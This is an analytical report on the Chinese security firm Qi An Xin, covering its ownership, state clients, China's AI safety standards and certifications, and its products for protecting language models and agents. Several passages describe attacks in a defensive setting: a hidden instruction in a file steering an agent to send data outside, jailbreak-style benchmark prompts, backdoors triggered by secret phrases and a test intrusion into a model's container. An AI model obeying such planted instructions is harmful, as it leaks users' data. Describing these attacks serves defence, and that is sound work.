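# Qi An Xin's place in China's AI safety and security ecosystem

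## The company, its owners and its state clients

Qi An Xin Technology Group (奇安信) is a Beijing cybersecurity company that has been listed since July 2020 on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology firms. It sells firewalls, antivirus software, monitoring platforms and the services of security engineers, mostly to government bodies, police forces, banks, power companies and other large organisations. Citing rankings by the market researcher IDC, the company says it has led the Chinese market for endpoint security software, which protects PCs and servers, for eight years running. It now also sells protection for large language models and for AI agents, which call tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

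Qi An Xin is a supplier in China's AI safety system. Standards committees and ministries set the requirements, research institutes do much of the testing, and public bodies and large enterprises pay for compliance. One view is that the company works on cybersecurity and content security and leaves the extreme risks of advanced AI to China's AI safety institutes. Whether that is right depends partly on what the company sells, who pays for it, and how one interprets the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

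### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the absence of accidental harm, and "security", protection from attackers. A Chinese document about "AI *anquan*" may concern a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a thief who copies a model's weights, and a translator has to guess which. The term covers at least four kinds of work.

AI for security means using AI to detect, analyse and respond to cyberattacks, as when a ministry's security team uses it to sort through intrusion alerts. Security of AI means protecting models, agents and their data from attack, leakage and misuse, for example by stopping an outsider from tricking the ministry's public chatbot into revealing personal files. Content security means filtering users' questions and the chatbot's answers for material that Chinese rules forbid or restrict. Frontier risk, which is more remote,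 is the risk of severe harm from the most capable systems, such as help with weapons, large-scale cyberattack, or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

Qi An Xin calls AI for security "security intelligence" (安全智能) and security of AI "intelligent security" (智能安全). The company's half-year report (奇安信, *2026年半年度报告*, 2026) presents them as the two main directions of its AI business. Qi An Xin's platform for running a security operations centre, AISOC, belongs to the first, and its gateway for controlling a company's AI applications belongs to the second.

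The categories overlap in practice. A prompt that tricks a model into writing banned text is both an attack and a content problem, and a tool that limits what an office agent may delete could also be of some use against a more capable agent that ignored its instructions. The evidence therefore needs careful reading, because a vendor can sell a great deal of AI *anquan* without having studied loss of control.

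### Out of Qihoo 360

The company grew out of Qihoo 360, the internet firm that Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong founded in 2005 and that became known for giving consumers free antivirus software. Qi took charge of selling to ministries and banks, which involves tenders, long contracts and engineers on the client's premises. The legal entity now called Qi An Xin dates from June 2014. In 2019 Qihoo 360 sold its stake, the business gave up the 360 brand, and China Electronics, an electronics and computing group owned by the central government, became a shareholder. Qi remained chairman, and he and Zhou now head rival companies.

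### Who owns it and who controls it

Qi An Xin's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告*, lists an investment arm of China Electronics as the largest shareholder, with 23.19% of the shares. But it names Qi Xiangdong as both controlling shareholder and "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities rules for whoever ultimately directs a company. Qi holds 21.92% in his own name, and a partnership that acts in concert with him holds another 7.28%, for a total of 29.20%. No shares carry extra votes.

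State-owned shareholders in the top ten hold about 26.4% of the company, less than Qi's bloc. Besides the China Electronics arm, they are an industrial investment fund with 1.84% and a Beijing investment group with 1.36%, both classed as state-owned legal persons. The China Electronics arm held about 5% directly at the start of 2025 and received the remaining 122 million of its shares during the year, but the company reported no change of control. The main holdings were the same on 30 June 2026.

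A founder controls Qi An Xin, but the company also does business with its largest shareholder, the China Electronics group. In 2025 companies in the group bought 543 million yuan of goods and services from Qi An Xin, or 12.37% of its sales, which made the group its second-largest customer. The group also rents property to the company and provided it with 479 million yuan of factoring and supply-chain finance, which are ways of turning unpaid bills into cash. The group's finance arm acts as a bank for Qi An Xin, which reported that at the end of June 2026 it had 806 million yuan on deposit there, more than half of its cash, and owed 850 million yuan in loans, up from 550 million six months earlier.

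### How much of the revenue comes from the state

According to the published breakdown, enterprises brought in 76.23% of Qi An Xin's core revenue in 2025. Government brought in 15.66%, or roughly 690 million yuan, and the police, prosecutors, courts and justice departments brought in 8.11%, or about 355 million yuan.

"Enterprise", however, includes state-owned enterprises. The company lists energy, power and telecoms companies owned by the central government among the clients its own sales teams serve. The contracts it describes for 2025 include a 60% share of a telecoms operator's antivirus purchase, work for the national oil and gas pipeline company and security services for several provincial branches of China Tobacco. Six industries (energy, finance, telecoms, "special", manufacturing and information technology) supplied more than 66% of core revenue. The report gives no separate share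 for state enterprises.

Qi An Xin also gives no figure for its "special industry" (特种行业) clients. It does not define the term, which Chinese security vendors commonly use for military and other classified customers. It does disclose that the share of these clients has risen year by year. Their projects earn thinner margins, and the company lists this among the reasons its gross margin fell by 5.67 percentage points in 2025, to 50.32%.

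Government, police and courts make up 23.8% of Qi An Xin's sales. Adding sales to China Electronics, which should fall under "enterprise", brings the state's share to about 36%. The true share is certainly higher, since it would include the pipeline company, the tobacco branches and the state-owned power companies, but Qi An Xin does not publish the figures needed to calculate it. The company also withholds the name of its largest customer, which accounted for 17.46% of sales, citing commercial confidentiality. That customer may be a distributor rather than a final user, as the top five include both.

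### What a state client buys

北京市城管执法局's *北京城管网络安全服务政府采购合同* is an April 2025 procurement contract between a Qi An Xin subsidiary and the support centre of Beijing's urban management enforcement bureau, whose officers police street trading, unlicensed building and similar matters. The price is 1,551,500 yuan for a year of "basic network security services", from 28 April 2025 to 27 April 2026.

Much of that is labour. The company stations one engineer at the bureau all year to watch the security equipment, set access rules and chase other contractors until they fix faults. It also provides at least 50 person-days of round-the-clock guard duty in "important periods". Specialists scan the servers and network devices for vulnerabilities twelve times, check configurations three times, run two emergency drills and send in one team to imitate a serious attacker's methods without breaking anything.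 They check at least 1.1 million lines of Java code for flaws and examine at least 560 of the interfaces through which the bureau's systems exchange data. If something goes wrong, the company must answer the phone within 15 minutes and have people on site within an hour.

The rest is software, including protection for 448 PCs and 43 servers that run on *xinchuang* systems and licences for 273 more such PCs. *Xinchuang* refers to the domestic hardware and software with which Chinese public bodies are replacing foreign products. Acceptance depends on targets such as zero major security incidents and a user satisfaction rate of at least 95%. The contract's stated basis is the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and Beijing's own rules for government networks.

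None of this protects an AI system. It includes only one modest use of AI for security, a service that finds suspicious network traffic with deep-learning models and other methods. One contract does not represent all the company's government work, and other clients do buy AI products. But this one shows the kind of relationship those products have to fit into, with an engineer already on site, a list of laws to satisfy and an annual budget.

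Qi An Xin runs a "three-level" security scheme in Xicheng, the central Beijing district where it has its headquarters. Qi described the scheme, which he calls the Xicheng model, in *专访齐向东*, a July 2026 interview on "digital-friendly" cities with 展 and 胡 (2026) of the state news agency Xinhua. It relies on a security operations centre that works around the clock, and he credits it with better security across the district at a lower cost of upgrading. This is the seller's own account, and it gives no price, contract or count of incidents before and after. The commercial advantage is that a district pays for continuous monitoring every year, whereas one that buys a firewall may not return for several years. In the first half of 2026 the company also won a contract for a city-level operations centre in a city it does not name.

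### Why public budgets decide its fortunes

Qi An Xin had revenue of 6.4 billion yuan and a small profit in 2023. Its revenue fell by a third in 2024.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net result (million yuan) | Net result without one-off items (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,442 | +72 | −97 |
| 2024 | 4,349 | −1,379 | −1,612 |
| 2025 | 4,392 | −1,287 | −1,526 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,497 | −411 | −755 |

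The company blames its 2025 loss first on the economy and the state of government finances, which it says led clients to cut budgets and delay projects, and vendors to lower prices as they competed for the remaining work. It also cites its own high research spending and its decision to turn down some business to protect its cash. By mid-2026 it saw clients with tight budgets maintaining existing systems instead of building new ones, and shifting their spending towards services, which earn less than products.

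Under the Beijing contract, the bureau pays in instalments that follow the budget year, starting with 70% of the 2025 allocation within a month of signing. It owes a penalty of 0.1% a day if it pays late, unless the delay comes from late treasury funding, so the supplier bears that risk. Across the company, the risk of late payment has become very large. At the end of 2025 customers owed Qi An Xin 7.3 billion yuan, far more than a year's revenue, and it had set aside 2.2 billion of that as doubtful.

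Qi An Xin's revenue also follows the public purchasing cycle. Clients tend to plan in the first half of the year and to issue tenders, accept delivered work and pay in the second, so the fourth quarter of 2025 brought in 35% of the year's revenue. Salaries are due every month, so a midyear loss is normal for the company, and its results are best compared with the same months of the previous year.

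On that comparison, 2026 has gone badly. Revenue from January to September fell 20% to 2.266 billion yuan, and the company lost 1.169 billion. Part of the change in its results is unrelated to clients, because the company owns stakes in other businesses and books changes in their value as profit or loss. Those changes added 370 million yuan to its results in the first half, which explains most of the gap between the two loss figures in the table. In the third quarter, the company lost about 758 million yuan on revenue roughly 30% lower than a year before. At a gross margin near 50%, the missing sales would account for some 165 million of that loss, and the business had lost 162 million before one-off items in the same quarter of 2025. More than half of the quarter's loss must therefore have come from elsewhere. A fall in the value of the same stakes is a likely source, though write-downs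 of unpaid bills could also have contributed.

Qi An Xin's research and development spending fell by 23% in 2025, to 1.09 billion yuan, and the number of research staff dropped from 2,536 to 2,250. The company attributes the lower spending partly to AI tools that make its programmers more productive. Even if so, it is doing its AI security work while cutting costs, and has strong reason to prefer work that a client will pay for within the year.

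### Qi Xiangdong's political role, and how far influence goes

Qi is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body that meets every March alongside the legislature. Members do not vote on laws, but they may submit proposals, and the conference passes these to the responsible ministries for a reply. The seat gives the head of a security company a recognised way to raise AI security with officials.

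His public recommendations closely match what his company sells, though they may well be sound. In the interview with 展 and 胡, he said that AI-driven attacks and the security flaws of AI itself make organisations afraid to use the technology even though they want to. He argued that China must make progress on "security intelligence" and "intelligent security" at the same time over the next five years. He recommended that the largest cities build city-level security operations centres, and he named five products that Qi An Xin had launched the week before. The dangers he described were attacks, leaks and flawed systems, and he did not mention loss of control.

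Qi An Xin's documented links to the state include the shareholding, the loans, the sales and the contract in Beijing. The company also reports that its Butian platform, where outside researchers submit software vulnerabilities, passes its data to the Ministry of Public Security, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the national vulnerability database. This makes the company useful to the authorities independently of any one sale.

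Influence over policy is harder to establish. A proposal in the advisory conference shows what Qi wanted, but only a ministry's reply or matching wording in a later rule would show that he got it. The claim that China Electronics steers Qi An Xin's work on AI is also an inference, based on the group's position as a shareholder, lender and major customer. Those roles give it obvious ways to press its wishes, and it would be surprising if management ignored them, but the filings record transactions on market terms and name Qi as the person in control.

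## How standards, tests and certificates create demand

Chinese organisations buy AI security products partly because rules require them or their suppliers to. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, sets the requirements, and TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, turns them into tests with pass marks. Providers of AI services run those tests on their own models and file with the regulator. Research institutes test and certify security products and the firms that sell them, and vendors show the certificates to buyers.

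### The duty to file

Interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing (备案) if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt organisations that use generative AI only internally, so a ministry's public chatbot can fall under the requirement while its internal drafting assistant does not.

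Qi An Xin sells help with compliance and is also subject to these rules. QAX-GPT, its language-model service for security work, carries a model-filing notice.

### The pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, is the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The T means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but its stated uses include filing, so it is the obvious standard for providers to prepare against. Its own English title translates *anquan* as "security", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because most of the text deals with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage.

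The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. The list includes neither loss of control nor help with weapons.

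Checks begin with the training data. The provider samples each source before collecting from it and drops the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must be clean.

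The provider also needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the finished model. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider has some freedom over the rest. The provider needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

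Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that answers residents' questions about public services. It tests its model with the smallest samples that the standard allows, and gets these invented results:

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | at least 90% | 917 (91.7%) | pass |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 | at least 90% | 888 (88.8%) | fail |
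| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | at least 95% | 288 (96%) | pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | at most 5% | 21 (7%) | fail |

The model fails because it has to meet every pass mark. The two failures are hard to fix together, because more safety training may reduce the number of bad answers but tends to make a model refuse more harmless questions. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every political topic. However, a company that tests itself also compiles its own questions, so its score depends partly on how hard it makes them.

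Under the standard's definition, the 90% pass rate applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing. A filter from a security vendor such as Qi An Xin could stop the company's chatbot's bad answers from reaching residents, but only changes to the model could raise the 88.8% pass rate.

Vendors can supply much of the rest. The provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it every week and refresh its question banks every month. It must also screen user input, watch for attacks hidden in prompts, audit the code it builds on and check the model for backdoors. Several of these tasks are ongoing, which suits vendors that sell subscriptions.

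Demand for filters comes more from organisations that deploy someone else's model. They often know little about the model's data or parameters, so they can only add guardrails or an external knowledge base afterwards, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT also says these measures cannot effectively prevent risks that arise inside the model. A guardrail vendor can therefore meet a real need of these clients without changing the underlying model.

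### Who writes the standards

The generative AI standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including state institutes, universities and model developers such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Three well-known security vendors that compete with Qi An Xin also took part: a Qihoo 360 company, Sangfor and Topsec. Qi An Xin is not on the list.

TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) is a draft guide on the secure use of AI that the committee's secretariat released for comment in January 2026. It lists 22 drafters, including Huawei, Ant and two state banks, followed by "etc." Neither Qi An Xin nor 360 is listed, but either could be one of the unnamed drafters.

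The guide would help security vendors regardless of who wrote it. It sorts AI applications into five levels of risk and rates the AI security maturity of each organisation that builds or runs one. If the rating is lower than the application's risk level, the organisation has to improve or be replaced by another. Systems on local servers need firewalls, intrusion detection and protection against malicious code, all standard products for a company like Qi An Xin. The guide also recommends repeating the safety tests every year.

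Two lists of drafters are a small sample. By early 2025, China had published twelve recommended national standards on AI security, plus one technical document and three guides, according to *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Qi An Xin may have worked on some of those documents.

TC260 now has a working group for this field, WG9. On 20 March 2026, the committee invited membership applications from companies, universities and institutes that were registered in China and worked in the field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Qi An Xin meets those conditions. The group held its first meeting within two weeks, at a TC260 event in Zhuhai. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports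 that the group has 89 members and is chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC names only a few foreign-owned members, such as Microsoft and Siemens, so its account does not show whether Qi An Xin is a member.

Membership would be valuable because WG9 is preparing two mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human companions. The other, which China Mobile is drafting at the regulator's request, covers agents. It would require controls on an agent's identity, its permissions and the tools it may call, as well as human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules could come too early. If the standard passes, manufacturers, developers and operators will all need such controls, which Qi An Xin has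 begun to sell.

### CAICT's report and its tests

CAICT turns broad requirements into working practice for industry. Its governance report proposes a framework that combines management and technical measures for developing models, deploying them and running applications on them. The examples come from firms such as Tencent, Ant, iFlytek and China Mobile, but Qi An Xin does not appear.

CAICT also runs a safety benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body for which it provides the secretariat. More than 30 organisations launched the benchmark, which uses over 20 attack methods and a million items of test data. To test models that write code, CAICT puts fragments of open-source projects into prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, then checks whether the model produces harmful code. This part of the benchmark has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages.

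Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, has followed the benchmark since its launch in April 2024. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he noted that the first version had tested for an "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity, but an update in early 2025 reported only on hallucination, which he took as a sign that the scope was shrinking. He later corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. The benchmark's second version lists "frontier" as one of its five dimensions, so CAICT has not limited itself to content security.

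CAICT's published results can be unflattering. In July 2025 it rated two of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". Ding notes that most of its other reported findings are anonymous, which makes them less useful to buyers choosing between products.

For the 2026 round, companies register, CAICT runs the tests in June and July, and then issues certificates and publishes results. The five categories are AI model safety, development platform safety, application safety, the use of AI for security, and AI infrastructure. The category on using AI for security includes a test of how well agents automate security work, for which Qi An Xin's AISOC would be a natural candidate.

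The only documented CAICT test of a Qi An Xin product does not involve AI. In March 2022, the company announced that its "zero trust" access system, which checks every user and device before letting them reach an application, was the first to pass a CAICT assessment of such systems. CAICT's AI evaluations are voluntary, so Qi An Xin may have no documented result simply because it did not enter.

### Voluntary commitments

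The China AI Industry Alliance also issued the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a set of six promises that companies can sign. Signatories promise to set up a safety team, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose risks and limits, and do safety research. The first 17 signatories include 360, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, but not Qi An Xin.

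By January 2026 the number of signatories had grown to 22, according to CAICT, and 18 companies had published accounts of what they were doing. CAICT's report does not name the five later signatories, so Qi An Xin could be one of them. The list of signatories also doesn't show whether Qi An Xin belongs to the alliance, because it is not a membership list.

Nearly all the first signatories develop AI models, and the promises suit such firms best. 360 builds general-purpose models as well as security products, which is probably a better explanation for its signing than a greater concern for safety. Qi An Xin's own model serves security work, so its absence from the list is weak evidence about its attitude to safety. Still, in December 2024 it had not publicly made the promises that 360, its closest rival, had made.

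In July 2025, CAICT launched a revised text, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI laboratory and others. It contains seven commitments. The seventh, on international cooperation, is new, and the sixth now includes assessing the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and preventing its misuse in high-risk situations.

That addition covers frontier risk only in the sense of people misusing powerful systems. The 2024 text had asked companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the 2025 version omits that phrase and no longer explicitly mentions loss of control.

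### Two honours from one evaluator

*奇安信AI安全资质落地 海外订单加速放量*, a November 2026 article on the financial news site 中财网 that relies on a brokerage note, describes Qi An Xin as one of the first holders of a "level one" AI security qualification and as a technical support unit for a national database of AI vulnerabilities.

The qualification comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state body that tests security products and rates security service firms. Level one is the lowest of five levels. CNITSEC's guide for applicants, *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026), calls it "basic execution".

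An applicant must employ at least four full-time certified security professionals and have had no AI security project fail acceptance in the past two years. It must also be able to carry out twelve kinds of work, including content security, which cover models, data, the systems they run on and applications. Assessors read documents, interview staff and watch demonstrations to judge the supplier's organisation and skills. They do not measure how many attacks its products stop. A first certificate costs 36,000 yuan, including three years of annual fees.

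财经网's *360首批获得国家级人工智能安全一级资质* (2026), a piece of company publicity, says the first batch included six firms but names only 360. It adds that 360's certificates in seven fields are all of the highest level yet issued. A level-one certificate can fit that description, because CNITSEC has issued nothing above level one in some fields, such as data security and cloud computing, according to its Q&A *信息安全服务资质申请常见问题解答*. Being in the first batch is better evidence of how quickly a firm applied than of how far it surpassed the others.

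The second honour is also connected to the same evaluator, CNITSEC. 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) places the AI vulnerability database under the national vulnerability database, CNNVD, which CNITSEC built and runs, according to 环球网's *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单 360获评核心级技术支撑单位*. Support units find flaws, report them and give early warning. 360 received the title of "excellent" support unit, and another rival, Venustech, announced its own selection in 启明星辰's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026).

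CNNVD has hundreds of support units, so the basic title is not rare, but only eleven hold its top "core" rank. For Qi An Xin, the role continues the work of its Butian platform. The word "national" should also be read with some care, because CAICT is building its own AI vulnerability database.

### From certificate to contract

Vendors quickly use certificates of this kind in their marketing. In September 2026, 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026) reported the first tests of "AI firewalls" against a standard that an industry association issued that year. Huawei's firewall passed, and the article recommended it for government, finance, energy and transport. The article names no other product that passed.

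It is harder to establish whether buyers demand such certificates. According to the brokerage note cited by 中财网, the CNITSEC qualification is a core threshold for purchases by large state clients and computing providers, and should bring in orders soon. This is a forecast by stock analysts, and a tender that made the qualification a condition of bidding would be much better evidence. The services contract of 北京市城管执法局, the Beijing enforcement bureau, predates the qualification and cites no AI standard.

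Orders had begun to rise before CNITSEC issued the first certificates in September. With its results for the first nine months of 2026, Qi An Xin reported AI security orders of 50 million yuan, up 223%, an increase the certificates can hardly explain. 中财网's *AI安全需求爆发 奇安信等厂商中标量增77%* (2026) counts 23 publicly announced contract wins by six vendors, including Qi An Xin, by late November, against 13 a year earlier. The count includes both products that protect AI and security products that merely use it, and it does not separate purchases that a rule required from those that followed an attack or a new AI project.

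The certificate probably matters most because it keeps a vendor from being excluded. An official who buys from a certified firm can defend the choice if something goes wrong, and once several rivals are certified, a vendor without the certificate has to explain why. At least two of Qi An Xin's rivals are collecting similar honours, so holding them does little to set the company apart, but it could lose business without them.

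### Do vendors profit from rules they help write?

A vendor that helps draft a standard can add requirements for work that only vendors do. Weekly keyword updates and monthly question banks create steady business, and three security firms helped draft the standard that contains them. Some of the public institutions that draft standards also test, rate or certify. The China Electronics Standardization Institute acts as TC260's secretariat, heads the list of drafters of the generative AI standard and runs the laboratory that tested Huawei's firewall. CNITSEC sells ratings of suppliers and helped draft the January 2026 guide, which would have suppliers rated for maturity. The certification centre CCRC, which also helped draft the generative AI standard, began certifying individual "AI security officers" in 2026 (人民网, *首批人工智能安全官证书颁发*, 2026).

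The case for including vendors is that they know how attacks work. Without them, a committee would struggle to specify checks for backdoors or hidden instructions in prompts, and might set requirements that no product could meet. Vendors were also far from a majority of the 41 drafters, who included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other developers. These developers have to pay for compliance, so they had a strong reason to resist pointless work. Their presence was a safeguard, though a weaker one for small developers and public bodies, which also bear costs and had fewer seats.

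Based on the available documents, the objection applies more to 360, Sangfor and Topsec than to Qi An Xin, which benefits from the generative AI standard but did not help draft it. That could change with the agent standard if the company is in WG9. The published list of drafters will show whether Qi An Xin took part, but judging its influence would also require the successive drafts and each member's comments.

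## What Qi An Xin sells for large models, and its rivals

Qi An Xin's products for large models protect different stages of a request. Suppose a buyer at a manufacturer asks the company's AI agent to compare the quotes in a supplier folder and email the result to a colleague. The agent sends the request to a language model, opens the files, writes a comparison and sends the email. Each step can go wrong differently, so a single check will not catch every problem.

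In the April 2025 issue of its magazine, Qi An Xin conceded that many vendors could not provide a complete defence for large models on their own, and that most Chinese products dealt only with particular problems (奇安信, 2025). The company listed five layers in its own defence: model assessment, attack detection, control of core data, user permissions and isolation.

### One request, step by step

The system first has to establish who is asking. In the February 2025 issue, 奇安信 (2025) gave the example of a company that connects a model to its personnel database without separating users' access rights, so that any employee can ask what a colleague earns and get the correct answer. In the buyer's case, the agent should open the supplier folder only if she could open it herself. Such checks do not stop an employee who misuses her legitimate access, or an intruder with a stolen login.

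An AI security gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they use, and inspects what passes between them, including prompts. Qi An Xin sells one, and IT168's *从模型调用到Agent协作，瑞数信息如何构建AI安全统一控制面？* (2026) explains how a competing gateway from River Security works. River's gateway gives all applications a single entry point and checks their identity. A specially trained detection model then checks for attempts to override the main model's instructions. It analyzes meaning, so rewording an attack won't necessarily get it through.

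Qi An Xin's magazine acknowledged that ordinary firewalls struggle with such attacks. But a detector that works by judgement will also miss some unfamiliar attacks and block some harmless requests. The buyer's message may be harmless while one of the quotes contains a hidden line telling the agent to send the whole folder to an outside address. A gateway that checked only what users type would miss that line.

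Data controls limit what reaches the model. River's gateway finds identity numbers, phone numbers and access keys and masks them in both directions. These are easy to recognise because they follow a pattern. A confidential price looks like any other price, so the company has to tell the system which files are sensitive.

The model itself needs testing before anyone uses it. In a model security assessment, testers attack the model and examine the software around it. They can find known weaknesses, but they may miss a backdoor that opens only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

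Even a safe model can be compromised through the servers it runs on. Qi An Xin's February 2025 issue describes a test attack on a large company's AI system. The testers used a previously unknown flaw to break into an internet-facing system, then another to take over the bastion host, the guarded machine through which administrators reach internal servers. From there they gained control of the container running the model. A real attacker could then have read the model's data, changed its answers or used its processors to mine cryptocurrency. As described, the attack did not depend on a malicious prompt, so a gateway that inspects prompts would not have stopped it.

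A content filter checks the model's answers for harmful or forbidden material. It would stop an insult or a banned political statement, but not a comparison that names the wrong supplier as the cheapest.

The agent then acts, so control of its tools is the most important check in this example. An agent security platform can let the agent email colleagues but not outside addresses, and require a person's approval before it deletes anything. These rules would block the hidden instruction in the quote even if the gateway had missed it. They would not prevent a permitted action that the buyer did not want, such as sending the comparison to the wrong colleague.

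Finally, an audit log records which model, files and tools the agent used. It does not prevent harm, but without it the company might never find out which quote contained the hidden instruction.

### Checking agents' add-ons

Agents gain abilities through add-ons called skills, which Qi An Xin's SafeSkill platform checks and hosts. The company launched it in March 2026 along with protection for OpenClaw, an agent nicknamed "lobster" in China. Qi An Xin counted nearly 750,000 skills on four main platforms, with 21,000 more added every day, according to 林 (2026) on the news site 环球网. The company forecast more than 8 million within a year, which is consistent with a steady 21,000 a day.

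In October 2026 Qi An Xin said that a very large technology group, which it did not name, had adopted SafeSkill. 证券时报's report of the sale, *奇安信AI安全新品SafeSkill落地某超大型科技集团*, lists three methods in its tags: analyzing a skill's code without running it, using a language model to interpret what the skill is meant to do, and comparing the skill with known threats.

In 2023 someone uploaded a package called gptplus to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It offered access to ChatGPT but also contained encoded instructions that downloaded malware. A code check can flag the encoded section and the download, but it cannot inspect a file that the add-on will fetch only after installation. A legitimate add-on can also do damage if someone tricks the agent into misusing it.

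### The servers that anyone could use

Qi An Xin's best-known evidence that clients need protection dates from early 2025, when ministries, hospitals and state companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models. The company searched with Hunter (鹰图), its platform for mapping internet-connected systems, and found 8,971 servers using Ollama, a free program for running language models. Of the 6,449 that were active, 88.9% (about 5,730) required no authentication.

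Anyone who found such a server could use its computing power, interrupt its service or delete the model. The company said attackers were already running automated scripts to find open servers and take over their processors, and that some servers had crashed.

The scan does not support the magazine's editorial, which took this result to mean that 88.9% of privately deployed models were exposed. The scan covered one program, and internet mapping finds only systems reachable from the internet, so it would miss models behind a company's firewall. The magazine also does not say how many of the servers belonged to companies or public bodies and how many to hobbyists. The scan does show that thousands of people had put a model online without access controls.

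It is also a weak argument for buying specialised AI products, because requiring a login or closing the server to the internet would solve most of the problem. Qi An Xin itself advised assessing the model and its components first, then adding protection and access controls, and later separating the AI system from the rest of the network.

### AI for security: QAX-GPT and AISOC

QAX-GPT and AISOC are useful even to clients with no AI applications to protect. QAX-GPT helps analysts in a security operations centre judge whether an alert is a real attack. QI-ANXIN's *QAX-GPT Security Robot v1.0*, a listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace in China, advertises faster detection and response when clients combine the model with AISOC and the company's network monitor, Tianyan.

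The user terms for QAX-GPT are more cautious. They say its answers are for reference only, do not guarantee their accuracy, and make users responsible for checking them and for anything they do as a result. The product therefore saves time only where checking an answer is faster than working it out. In 2025 CAICT listed six Qi An Xin products on its map of AI-enabled security products, the most of any vendor by the company's count, but it did not test products for the map.

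Qi An Xin also uses QAX-GPT in a product for protecting agents, which it launched with Huawei's AI chip business, Ascend, in September 2026. According to 紫牛新闻's *奇安信联合华为昇腾发布智能体安全联合解决方案* (2026), QAX-GPT supplies the security judgements, while another component, QAgent, organises tasks and calls tools. The product inspects exchanges with models, controls skills and tools, records what agents do and assesses their security. It runs on the client's premises, so data does not leave the organisation.

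To make that affordable, Qi An Xin cut QAX-GPT from 32 billion parameters to 7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights would shrink from about 64 gigabytes to 14. The software also processes prompts and generates answers in separate stages, and it reuses earlier computation on text that several prompts share.

By the company's measure, the smaller model kept 98.43% of the original's performance in judging threats. This is a relative score, not an accuracy rate. If the original judged 90% of alerts correctly, the smaller one would get about 88.6% right, or roughly 140 more mistakes a day for a client with 10,000 daily alerts. The announcement does not give the original's accuracy or describe the test. The type of mistake also matters, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, while a missed attack may go unnoticed for months.

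### A small business so far

In June 2026 Qi Xiangdong told a Beijing security conference that securing AI itself, from models to humanoid robots, was the industry's most explosive source of growth (环球网, 2026). Qi An Xin's orders do not show this yet.

Qi An Xin's AI orders rose 223% to more than 50 million yuan in January to September 2026, and AISOC accounted for more than 35 million yuan of that, up 366%, according to 金融界's *奇安信前三季度AI相关产品订单总额超5000万元，预计四季度POC测试转化为AI产品规模化订单及收入* (2026). AI orders equal about 2% of the company's revenue for the same period, which 每日经济新闻's *AI订单量大增223%、出海暴涨139%！奇安信2026年前三季营收22.66亿元* (2026) reports as 2.266 billion yuan.

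Orders and revenue are different measures, so that percentage gives only a sense of scale. An order is a signed commitment, but a company books revenue as it delivers, sometimes in a later year. A client can also delay or reduce a project after signing.

Everything other than AISOC brought in roughly 15 million yuan of orders. The gateway, the agent platform, SafeSkill and model assessments together accounted for at most that much, since some of the orders may have been for other AI tools for security teams. The growth rates imply that non-AISOC orders were worth about 8 million yuan a year earlier, so they nearly doubled while AISOC's more than quadrupled.

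As of 12 November, leading manufacturers and carmakers were still trying out the gateway and the agent platform. Qi An Xin expected those trials to lead to large orders by year-end. The company's sales usually peak in the fourth quarter, so its full-year results should be a fair test of that forecast.

### Rivals with similar products

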